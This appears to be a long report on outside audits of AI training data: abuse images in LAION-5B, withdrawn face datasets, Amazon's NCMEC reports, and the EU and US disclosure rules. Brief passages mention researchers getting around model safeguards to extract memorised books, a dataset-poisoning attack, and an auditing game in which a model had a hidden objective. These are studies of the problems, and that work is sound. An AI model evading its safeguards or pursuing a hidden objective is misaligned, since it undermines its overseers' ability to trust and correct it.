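The reward for this effort may be small. The Soofi S consortium's technical report credits "community members" with finding the leaked exam. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's rules for outside security researchers restrict when the researchers can disclose a flaw. Companies have good reasons to want time to fix a flaw, but an academic who is counting on a publication may choose a subject with fewer conditions.

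New AI laws could add another obstacle, now that outsiders use AI models to search. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined bills in seven US states, and four of the bills had become law. The bills neither make researchers liable nor protect them, but many require large developers to plan for cyberattacks involving their models. Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, infers that developers will make their models refuse more requests that look like hacking. If so, a model might refuse an auditor's request to look for working passwords in a dataset.

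### Proposals for reporting and protection

Longpre and Appel announced remedies in March 2025, on behalf of 34 authors from universities, companies and non-profits. Researchers would fill in a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and, where relevant, how often it occurs. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules (a "safe harbour"), and would extend their bounties from security flaws to other kinds. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, including data suppliers, and publish it after a delay.

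A central channel could help especially with datasets, because a fault in one may affect every derivative dataset and every model trained on them. But its staff could alert the affected developers only if they knew what those developers had trained on, which most don't disclose. The case for delaying publication also depends on the fault. It makes sense to keep quiet about a live key until its owner has cancelled it, whereas publishing the share of hateful captions in LAION gives nobody a new means of attack.

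In 2026 members of the same group built part of this system, a website called FLARE-AI where a reporter answers at least six questions and can then send the result to several organisations. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. They acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports. They also acknowledge that large companies can connect their systems to it more easily than small ones can, and that people disagree about which behaviour counts as a flaw. They leave flaws that spread through shared training data to future work, which limits what FLARE-AI can do so far for dataset auditors.

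Another objection, suggested by the experience at DEF CON, is that easier reporting will bring organisations more reports, many of which may be weak. A standard form saves the reporter's time and some of the recipient's, but somebody still has to judge whether the claim is true.

Adoption was still limited by mid-2026. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on July 1, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. HackerOne had announced a safe harbour for AI research in a January press release (2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if others do. Adoption is voluntary, and only 171 of the 590 programmes that pwnkit counted had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing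 through their own programmes.

HackerOne's safe harbour would also only partly protect a dataset auditor. Its standard text covers only research on the adopting company's own systems and does not bind third parties. The publisher of a URL-list dataset cannot give permission on behalf of the thousands of websites that host the pictures, and the owner of a chat collection cannot authorise anyone to test a key that belongs to a Brazilian lender.

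The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary flaw-reporting programme and set up a national database. The bill gives researchers no legal protection. Its definition of a flaw, which nearly repeats FLARE-AI's, refers to undesirable effects "from use of an artificial intelligence system", so it might not cover a passport scan in a dataset that nobody has yet used for training. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, presents the programme as a way for AI developers to disclose flaws in their own models and does not mention outside researchers.

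### Do audits make developers publish less?

Developers have reasons not to let others look. A developer that publishes its training data gives critics and opposing lawyers evidence they would otherwise have to fight to get. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says few companies help outsiders test their models, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products."

The best-known example involves copyright. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model named Books3 as a source of training data. In July, three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta and cited that paper. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. Meta may well have decided on the vaguer wording before the lawsuit, though the timing suggests a connection. OpenAI had already withheld details of GPT-4's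 data that March, citing competition and safety.

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, the non-profit behind The Pile, wrote in 2025 that researchers at some companies had blamed lawsuits for their inability to publish work on data. Her account is second-hand and EleutherAI campaigns for openness, but what she reports is more direct evidence of companies' motives than any count of releases.

The shift in downloads away from models with available training data is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The same is true of the 2025 fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though the index also added new questions and companies that year.

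This evidence is mostly about lawsuits. The evidence that audits alone have discouraged publication is weaker, and several developers have kept publishing after embarrassing audits. LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset after Thiel's report, and the Soofi S consortium published an account of its own mistake. But LAION is a non-profit and the consortium is publicly funded, and both had made openness part of their purpose. A company that gains little from publishing its data is easier to deter. If it decides never to publish, it usually leaves no public record of why.

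A fair test would compare what developers published before and after an audit with what similar developers, whose data nobody had audited, published over the same years. The answer matters more as AI makes data easier to search, because outsiders then have more reason to check released data, but developers are also more likely to regret releasing it.

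## What happens after an outsider finds a problem?

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on December 19, 2023, the day before Thiel published his report on the dataset's links to child abuse images. It also took down the derivative datasets it knew of and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is partly fair, because LAION acted on the day it heard and would probably have taken the links offline sooner if it had been warned earlier. But LAION's lead engineer had said in 2021 that some illegal links might have slipped through.

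### Cleaning the list

Thiel at first expected that LAION could simply find the illegal links and delete them. He told Hendrix that the record of changes made this difficult. Developers keep such datasets in repositories with version control, software that logs every change to a file. If LAION had deleted only the 2,000 links, the log would have been a public list of links to abuse images. Hiding the log wouldn't have helped much, because anyone with the old version could compare it with the new one. Thiel concluded that a safe new version would have to leave out a lot of other material.

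LAION did this in Re-LAION-5B, which it released on August 30, 2024. It began with hash matching. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied 3,114. LAION compared them with hashes of the pictures in its own dataset, which it had computed in 2023 to guard against the poisoning attack that Carlini and colleagues had described. Nobody had to open a link. The comparison matched 2,236 entries. (The matches that LAION lists for the three sources add up to 2,861, presumably because some entries were on more than one list.)

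LAION then deleted all entries that combined a very high score for unsafe content with suspicious words in the caption. About 65 million entries went in total, so the illegal links made up only a tiny share of the deletions:

65,000,000 ÷ 2,236 ≈ 29,000

LAION considers the list of differences safe to use because only one in every 29,000 deletions is a suspected link, and other groups can clean their own copies with it. The other deletions only partly hide the suspected links, which are still about 90 times more common among the deleted entries than they were in the whole dataset. However, LAION thinks that more than half of the suspected links are dead.

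LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the dataset's links to abuse images known to its partners. The count doesn't refute claims that the dataset held many thousands, though LAION says it does, because the comparison used exact hashes. It therefore missed resized copies of known images and abuse images that nobody had yet identified. The total is also lower than the 3,226 suspected instances in Thiel's report.

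The clean version is less open than the original, because users must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it. Researchers have still adopted it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new dataset built from it, and *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it because the original is no longer available. Each holder of an older copy has to run the comparison, and LAION cannot check who has. Taylor and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers still widely used LAION-Aesthetics, a selection from the original dataset, to train image models.

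### Models trained on the old data

Nine days after his report came out, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no platform that had removed a trained model, although most of the harm was "really in the models". He was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download. It was trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B that included sexual images, and he estimated that people had built thousands of other models from it. In Fortune (2023), he urged legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of it, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images.

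The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed it on August 29, 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, asked why it was still there. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests the question had some effect.

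The model stayed in circulation after the removal. Someone unconnected with Runway runs a mirror of the deleted page (Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). In a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published that November, the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that offenders on the dark web still used models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any others to generate abuse images.

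Training the model again without the illegal pictures might not have solved the problem either. In a passage of his report quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, Thiel wrote that these pictures probably influence a model's output, but not necessarily much beyond its ability to combine what it learned from separate, legal pictures. A developer who deleted only the 2,236 links could therefore end up with a model nearly as dangerous. Thiel thought newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved somewhat, but some of that improvement had come with less openness about the training data. He also pointed out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests and check the output, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

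Suspicion can spread to models that are probably unaffected. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns that PLIP, a model for medical images, may have learned from abuse material because its developers used 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B. At the rate in Thiel's report, about one suspected image in 1.8 million, a random selection of that size would have less than a 2% chance of containing one, and a selection of medical pictures would probably have an even lower chance. The paper is right, though, that developers who build on a dataset or model often have no reliable way to learn that somebody has found a fault in it.

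### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

The most careful study of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn is *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021). It covers MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's face recognition dataset of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, a dataset for testing software that tracks people across several cameras. The creators of both withdrew them in April 2019, after Adam Harvey's investigation. Peng and colleagues listed the datasets derived from them, collected papers that cited the originals or the derivatives, and examined about a fifth of these papers to see which data the researchers had used.

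| What remained after the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
| Available derivatives with original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories offering trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying the last row by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses in a single year. These are minimums because Peng and colleagues had no systematic way to find every derivative. Most uses were through derivatives, so blocking the original download would have made little difference.

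The way Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M probably didn't help. It told a reporter that it had done so "because the research challenge is over", and left only filler text on the website. Taking down the website also removed the licence, which had banned redistribution and commercial use. Of 21 repositories with models trained on the data, only three carried over the non-commercial restriction. By contrast, the creators of Tiny Images explained why they had withdrawn it and asked people to stop using it. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) show a catalogue page that repeats this warning, but they found that the field has no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Sridharan, Ananny and colleagues (2021) had proposed one after finding several withdrawn datasets still in circulation.

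A corrected dataset can fail to replace a faulty one even when nobody objects to the correction. Longjohn and colleagues describe a set of German bank records from 1994 whose documentation mixed up the codes for eight columns. Customers who rented their homes, for instance, appeared as owners. A statistician traced the original sources and published a corrected version in 2019, but the old one has remained in wide use.

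Nobody seems to have repeated Peng and colleagues' full count. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Use may have fallen, but the two teams searched in different ways. The later paper also says that the withdrawn datasets are no longer public, which Peng and colleagues had shown to be wrong for MS-Celeb-1M.

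Derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M are still in use. *MSConv* (2025) describes a face-recognition system trained on one with 5.1 million pictures. *How Private is Private?* (2026) draws on another. It acknowledges the criticism of MS-Celeb-1M and releases only scripts and file names, so that users get the pictures from "the original providers". Microsoft stopped providing the original dataset seven years ago. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that unavailable face datasets are "frequently redistributed online".

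Some dataset makers now plan for withdrawals. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots, promises to remove a participant's videos from the copies its makers control within 14 business days, but warns participants that its makers cannot recall copies held by others. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked recordings, will be open only to verified academic researchers. Its makers will keep a list of recipients, tell them about each withdrawal and require them by contract to delete the material. These rules make a correction more likely to reach the copies, but limiting access to academics also shuts out people like Harvey, an artist, and Mark Russo, the app developer whose complaint led to the removal of NudeNet.

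### Official corrections that datasets lack

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tested whether corrections that journals and public bodies have already published reach datasets. Gracia preregistered the study, recording the methods and predictions for each step before carrying it out.

A comparison of titles and dates found that peS2o, an open collection of research papers for training language models, contained about 12,229 of 38,422 scientific papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. In a sample of 145 of the matched papers, 115 (79%) had nothing in the collection to show that they had been retracted. A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or for being published twice.

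Gracia also examined a dataset of European Union laws. Of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, and the dataset still had the original errors. For example, one French text in the dataset requires certain records to be kept for at least one year, but the corrected law says two years.

Six of the study's controls failed, including those for both of these steps. In the first check of the retracted papers, only 25 of 30 matches were right. Gracia kept the matching rule, found that it was right in 145 of 150 new cases, and adjusted the estimate. In the search for errors in EU law, only 24 of 30 checks passed. Gracia changed the search rule, and all 30 checks in a new sample passed, but the new rule was not preregistered. Two other failures led Gracia to abandon an attempt to measure how often the legal errors occur on the web, and the last two affected the study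 of papers that cite retracted work. An AI model did nearly all the reading and checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that is developing the measurement tool. The main finding, that many corrections are missing, is probably right, but the exact percentages need an independent check.

It is less clear that these gaps make models worse. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages, and 45% of the answers that committed to one version gave the wrong one. But a model trained on the legal data showed no stronger preference for the errors than the model it was built from. When Gracia put both versions in the prompt, each labelled with its date, the four larger models chose the correct one at least 99% of the time. Dataset makers could add similar labels to their documents, though nobody has tested whether a model would learn from them in training.

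### Who has to act

In 2022 an artist known as Lapine searched for herself on Have I Been Trained and found that LAION-5B linked to photographs her doctor had taken of her in 2013 (Ars Technica, *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set*, 2022). Hong and colleagues recount that when she asked for the pictures to be removed, one of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images".

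That answer is partly right, because if the website deletes a picture, LAION's link to it stops working and nobody else can download it from there. But Lapine would have had to persuade a website owner she had never dealt with to delete the picture, and LAION could have deleted its own link whatever the website did.

Two years later, LAION did delete links for a larger complainant, Human Rights Watch. Fortune (2024) reported that the organisation had found at least 170 links to photos and personal details of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links in two batches. LAION could confirm private information behind only some of them, but it removed all that matched its dataset. It was already rebuilding the dataset, which made the request much easier to grant.

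Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share datasets, was slow to act on a complaint about quality. The statistician Adrian Barnett told Kaggle that a dataset of pictures supposedly showing stroke patients was "scientific nonsense". Many of the people had a different condition, and others were celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Kaggle left the dataset online until Barnett traced four pictures to a Canadian dental journal and the journal complained about copyright. By July 2026 the page showed only an error message, with no explanation for people who had used the data.

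Barnett and his student Alexander Gibson had also examined two tables of supposed patient records on Kaggle, one about stroke and one about diabetes. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they found 124 papers with models built on these tables, and 86 review articles that cited those papers. Kaggle said the datasets did not break its rules. Journals have since retracted several of the papers, but the stroke table is still online. In July, researchers who had used it in a new paper defended the choice by saying that more than 100 articles had already used it, a figure they took from Barnett's criticism.

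### What openness gives wrongdoers

People who want to misuse a dataset can use the same tools as auditors. Hong and colleagues warn that a search engine for LAION-5B can help someone gather personal information. The makers of CommonPool published the position of each detected face so that software could blur it, but anyone can use those coordinates to extract the faces. Truffle Security's scanner for passwords and keys is free, so a criminal could have used it to find many of the 221,303 working credentials the company reported.

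A wrongdoer also has an easier task. A thief may need only one working key, while an auditor has to find the keys, reach their owners and persuade them to act. But much of this material was on the public web before anyone put it in a dataset. Keeping CommonPool closed would have made the résumés harder to collect in bulk, but it would not have removed them from the websites where they appeared. Withdrawing a dataset may hinder auditors more than wrongdoers, who have no reason to delete their copies.

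An auditor can reduce the risk by reporting a problem to the people who can fix it before telling the public, and by leaving out details that would help an attacker. Truffle did both with the credentials it found. Thiel gave LAION hashes of the abuse images, which LAION could use to find the links without publishing them.

Early disclosure works especially well for passwords and keys because their owners can revoke them. Revoking a key makes every copy useless, including those in derivative datasets and any that a model has memorised. The Brazilian lending company could disable every copy of its leaked Amazon key without contacting any dataset owners. Revocation cannot undo an earlier theft, and reaching the owners of more than 200,000 credentials takes a lot of work. Still, for credentials, the benefit of letting outsiders search probably outweighs the risk if the auditor gives the owners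 time to act.

The case for public release is weaker for faces and medical photographs. People can't replace their faces, and an audit that finds someone's picture does little for them unless somebody deletes the copies. Controlled access like that planned for BabelFake may be a better compromise for this kind of data, even though fewer people can then check it.

### Datasets, copies and models

Acting on a report is the last of the four steps from release to repair, and it involves up to three repairs. Somebody has to correct the dataset, people who hold copies have to correct those, and developers have to replace or withdraw the models trained on it.

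| Case | Dataset | Copies and derivatives | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | LAION withdrew it and released a cleaned version | Some new work uses the cleaned version; holders must clean old copies themselves | Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, but mirrors remain |
| Abuse images in NudeNet | Academic Torrents removed it | No known recall | No known withdrawal |
| Children's photographs in LAION-5B | LAION removed the reported links | Holders must clean old copies themselves | No known retraining |
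| Lapine's medical photographs | LAION referred her to the website | No known recall | No known retraining |
| Faces in MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft withdrew it | Researchers still used derivatives in 2026 | 20 repositories still offered models in 2021 |
| People in DukeMTMC | Its creators withdrew it | Two derivatives were still available in 2021 | Peng and colleagues found none on offer |
| False stroke pictures on Kaggle | Kaggle removed them over copyright | New papers still used them in 2026 | Journals retracted some papers about the models |
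| Retracted papers in peS2o | Most of those sampled had no warning | Unknown | No demonstrated effect |

After an outsider found a problem, the dataset itself was usually corrected, at least partly, but copies were corrected much less often. In none of these cases is a model documented as having been retrained. The table favours well-known cases, whose makers were under unusual pressure to respond, so the record for obscure datasets is probably worse.

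The law seems to have influenced the response more than the strength of the evidence did. LAION took its dataset down within a day when the problem was illegal images, and Kaggle acted on a copyright claim over four pictures after rejecting a much broader complaint that the data was worthless. There are exceptions, such as Tiny Images, whose creators withdrew it over offensive labels. But an outsider who finds biased or mislabelled data usually has no legal claim and has to rely on the maker's goodwill.

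## Are problems in closed training data found less often?

Outsiders find fewer problems in closed data because they can rarely search it. Insiders can search all of it before training, but they usually don't have to tell anyone what they find. The main exception is child abuse images, which online services in the US must report to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse, when they find them. NCMEC's records therefore give a partial view of what companies find in their own training data.

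### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data it had collected to train its AI models. According to Amazon, it checked billions of items, removed 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM before training, and reported them to NCMEC. People later reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376, while the other 99.6% were false alarms.

Amazon's tool used hash matching. The company told Bloomberg, whose investigation appears in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold". A loose threshold catches more altered copies of known images, but also more unrelated pictures. Suppose that Amazon scanned five billion items (it says only "billions"). The chance of a false alarm on a harmless item was then

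1,093,671 ÷ 5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.022%, or about one in 4,600

Even that low error rate produced far more false alarms than real finds, because abuse images are so rare. On the same assumption, Amazon confirmed about one item in 1.1 million as abuse material, and Thiel's group suspected about one in 1.8 million in LAION-5B. The searches used different methods, but the figures give no reason to think that web pictures collected by a company are any cleaner to begin with.

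Amazon lost little by deleting a million harmless items from a collection of billions, but NCMEC could not act on the million reports it received. The reports did not include where the pictures had come from, so NCMEC could not ask websites to remove them or help the police find the children. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash.

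Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, because the data came from third parties (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). An Amazon representative gave NCMEC the further reason that the company had designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the underlying content, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

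Amazon was later able to provide some of the missing information. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies. Two weeks after his letter, Amazon (2026) replied that it had withdrawn the false reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them. By August, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people were checking matches before Amazon reported them, and the reports included the files and their sources.

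### How the public misread the reports

NCMEC's reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for several reasons. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline said AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how other journalists and a press release for a Senate bill repeated this interpretation for half a year. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper ran a correction the next day that still did not mention training data.

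In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn then interpreted all 380,000 as known images of real victims, but added a day later that many were probably false matches. If the error rate for the whole year held for those six months, only about 1,500 were real matches. Amazon could have explained in one sentence what it was reporting, but the public found out only after journalists asked, and learned the number of confirmed images only after a senator asked.

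Less is known about other companies. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found possible CSAM in training data and reported it. Meta said it searches for CSAM but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in AI training data from companies other than Amazon in 2025. An NCMEC official had earlier told Bloomberg that these companies made only "a handful of reports", but the official may have been comparing them with Amazon's million. Amazon's experience also suggests that 12,000 reports may not mean 12,000 abuse images.

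Known abuse images are probably not found less often in closed training data. Amazon confirmed 4,376 in a year, whereas outside organisations validated 1,008 in LAION-5B, the largest such discovery in open data. Amazon also removed its images before training, and none of the outside audits came that early. However, other people could use LAION's list of deletions to clean their copies of LAION-5B. Other developers cannot use Amazon's findings in this way because Amazon has not published where the images were.

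### Google and Imagen

In May 2022 Google presented Imagen, an image generator, and said it would not release the model to the public yet. One reason was the training data, which included LAION-400M. Google cited an audit, usually described as internal, that had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that dataset.

The case shows that an insider who finds a problem can hold back a model before anyone uses it. Runway, by contrast, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 eight months after Thiel's report, when copies had already spread widely. But Google gave no counts that would have helped other users of LAION-400M decide what to delete, and Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had reported similar problems in that dataset seven months before Google did. Google also trained Imagen on a large private dataset that outsiders could not check.

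Insiders don't always check their data either, or recognise the problems they see. The Soofi S consortium had its data for months without noticing that it contained an exam, which outsiders spotted within weeks. A company that made the same mistake with closed data might never learn of it.

### Getting in from outside

Outsiders have three main ways to learn about closed data without the developer's cooperation.

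Outsiders can try to get a model to repeat training data it has memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models and recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They first had to get around safeguards in two of the models. The researchers ran these tests in August and September 2025 and gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing.

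This proves that the models had learned from the book's text, which their developers had not disclosed, but not where the text came from, since a popular book appears on many websites. The method also requires already having the text, so an author can test for her own novel, but nobody can use the method to list all the books in the data. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that a book is absent from the data. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the book, but the models may well have trained on those books too.

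A lawsuit can reveal more, because a court can make a company hand over records. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a case brought by authors, a judge wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022 for a central library, from which it drew training data. The judge held that training on books was lawful but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement included a list of nearly half a million works that authors could search for their own. The delay of three to four years was about the same as for Books3, a public dataset that a journalist investigated, but the lawsuit was far more expensive than the journalist's investigation.

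Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to the data itself, under strict limits. In its suit against OpenAI, the New York Times had experts search training data on machines that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' work, apparently by accident. Confidentiality orders usually stop such experts from publishing what they see. The experts also search for their client's articles, not for hateful text or leaked exams.

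Leaks are the least predictable way for outsiders to learn what is in closed training data. In July 2024, 404 Media published details of an internal Runway spreadsheet that listed thousands of YouTube videos, and websites offering pirated films, as material for training a video generator. Such leaks can reveal sources that a company would never have disclosed. But they depend on an employee willing to take the risk, and a list of possible training material doesn't prove that the company trained on every item.

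All three examples concern copyright. Authors, newspapers and film studios can identify their own work, and a court may award them large sums. People whose résumés are in a closed dataset have neither advantage. Extraction has sometimes recovered personal details too, but lawsuits and leaks are unlikely to expose a biased filter or a few thousand mislabelled pages.

### The European summary

New disclosure laws are meant to make outsiders less dependent on chance and legal action. The EU's AI Act requires model providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, and this rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

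Developers fill in a six-page template with general information about the model and the size of its data, a list of data sources (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and AI-generated data), and the steps they took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Bertuzzi (2025) notes in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the template requires the top 10% of crawled domain names but doesn't make clear how to identify them.

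Few developers published summaries at first. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the researchers' running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and 46 other models that appeared to need one.

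The lab grades summaries on how clear and complete they are ("transparency") and on whether people could act on them ("usefulness"). The best grades went mostly to projects such as Apertus and Pleias, which already publish their data or describe it in detail. Most of the summaries from the largest companies got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and the lab campaigns for stricter compliance, but the summaries support its main criticism.

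OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text and more than a billion images. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but the summary lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Its section on illegal content is two sentences long and says that OpenAI's measures "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. A reader cannot tell which of these OpenAI used, or what it found.

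Other companies' summaries have the same gaps. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not say which release they used. No summary listed any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits, and xAI's section on illegal content did not mention CSAM.

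Enforcement may improve this. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself. If a summary leaves out a source, the regulator may well learn of it only through an employee or a court case.

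### California's law

Since January 2026, California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works, and how they cleaned it. According to Goodwin (2026), the law also seems to cover companies that substantially modify somebody else's model.

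OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first large developers to post disclosures. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the filings as broad, with little detail about particular datasets. The filings may still comply, since the law requires only a high-level summary.

xAI objected even to this law and sued in December 2025, arguing that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge refused to block the law, and in May 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to overturn that decision, according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) cites the abuse images found in training datasets as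 one reason the state needs the law, and says that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

### Would a summary have exposed the problems?

That defence of the law is weak for abuse images, because a summary would not have exposed the ones in LAION-5B. The table shows whether an honest summary that names every main source would have exposed other problems that outsiders found by examining full datasets. Most companies have published less than that.

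| Problem | Would a summary have exposed it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated books in Books3 | Partly | It would name the pirate library, but not the authors |
| Slurs as labels in Tiny Images | Indirectly | It would name WordNet, whose word list anyone can read |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | No | It would describe the filter, not what the filter missed |
| Hateful captions in LAION-2B-en | No | LAION had not checked the captions for hate speech |
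| Private documents in CommonPool | Only as a general risk | The makers had already given a general warning |
| Leaked exam in Soofi S | No | The consortium thought it had only practice questions |
| Bias in LAION's aesthetics filter | No | The EU template doesn't ask about filters for quality |
| Working passwords on Hugging Face | No | The uploaders presumably didn't know they were there |

Even when developers have noticed a fault, they don't always have to disclose it. In the EU template, developers are asked how they removed illegal content, but not how much they found. Amazon could describe its hash matching without mentioning the 4,376 confirmed images. A question about the number and origin of confirmed items would add little work for developers, since they have to report the CSAM anyway.

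Summaries could be more useful as pointers to data that is already open. If OpenAI said which Common Crawl releases it had used, an outsider could search several recent ones with infini-gram mini and find pages that GPT-6 Astra might have learned from. The results would include many pages that OpenAI's filters had removed, so a match wouldn't prove that the model was trained on that page. But a journalist or regulator could ask the company about it.

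### Between open and closed

A developer that won't publish its data could still let some people check it, or let everyone check part of it.

Access for vetted researchers comes closest to full release. Researchers who can read the data may notice something nobody thought to ask about, and the public never gets a copy of the faces or medical records in it. In Anthropic's auditing game, all three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data found the hidden objective. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides similar access for social media, letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a system built for universities might have turned away Harvey, Russo and Champandard. If developers make that choice, they can favour friendly researchers or restrict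 what the researchers publish.

Shared hash lists require much less trust, because a developer can check closed data against one without showing the data to anyone. A data scientist at Thorn, which supplies detection tools, told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked for help cleaning datasets over the past year. But the lists miss new images, and Amazon's false alarms show that people still have to check the matches. Companies also need to share what they find. If they passed the addresses of confirmed images to a central body that warned other developers, one company's scan could clean many datasets. Hash lists are little help with bias or wrong labels, which have no fixed fingerprint to match.

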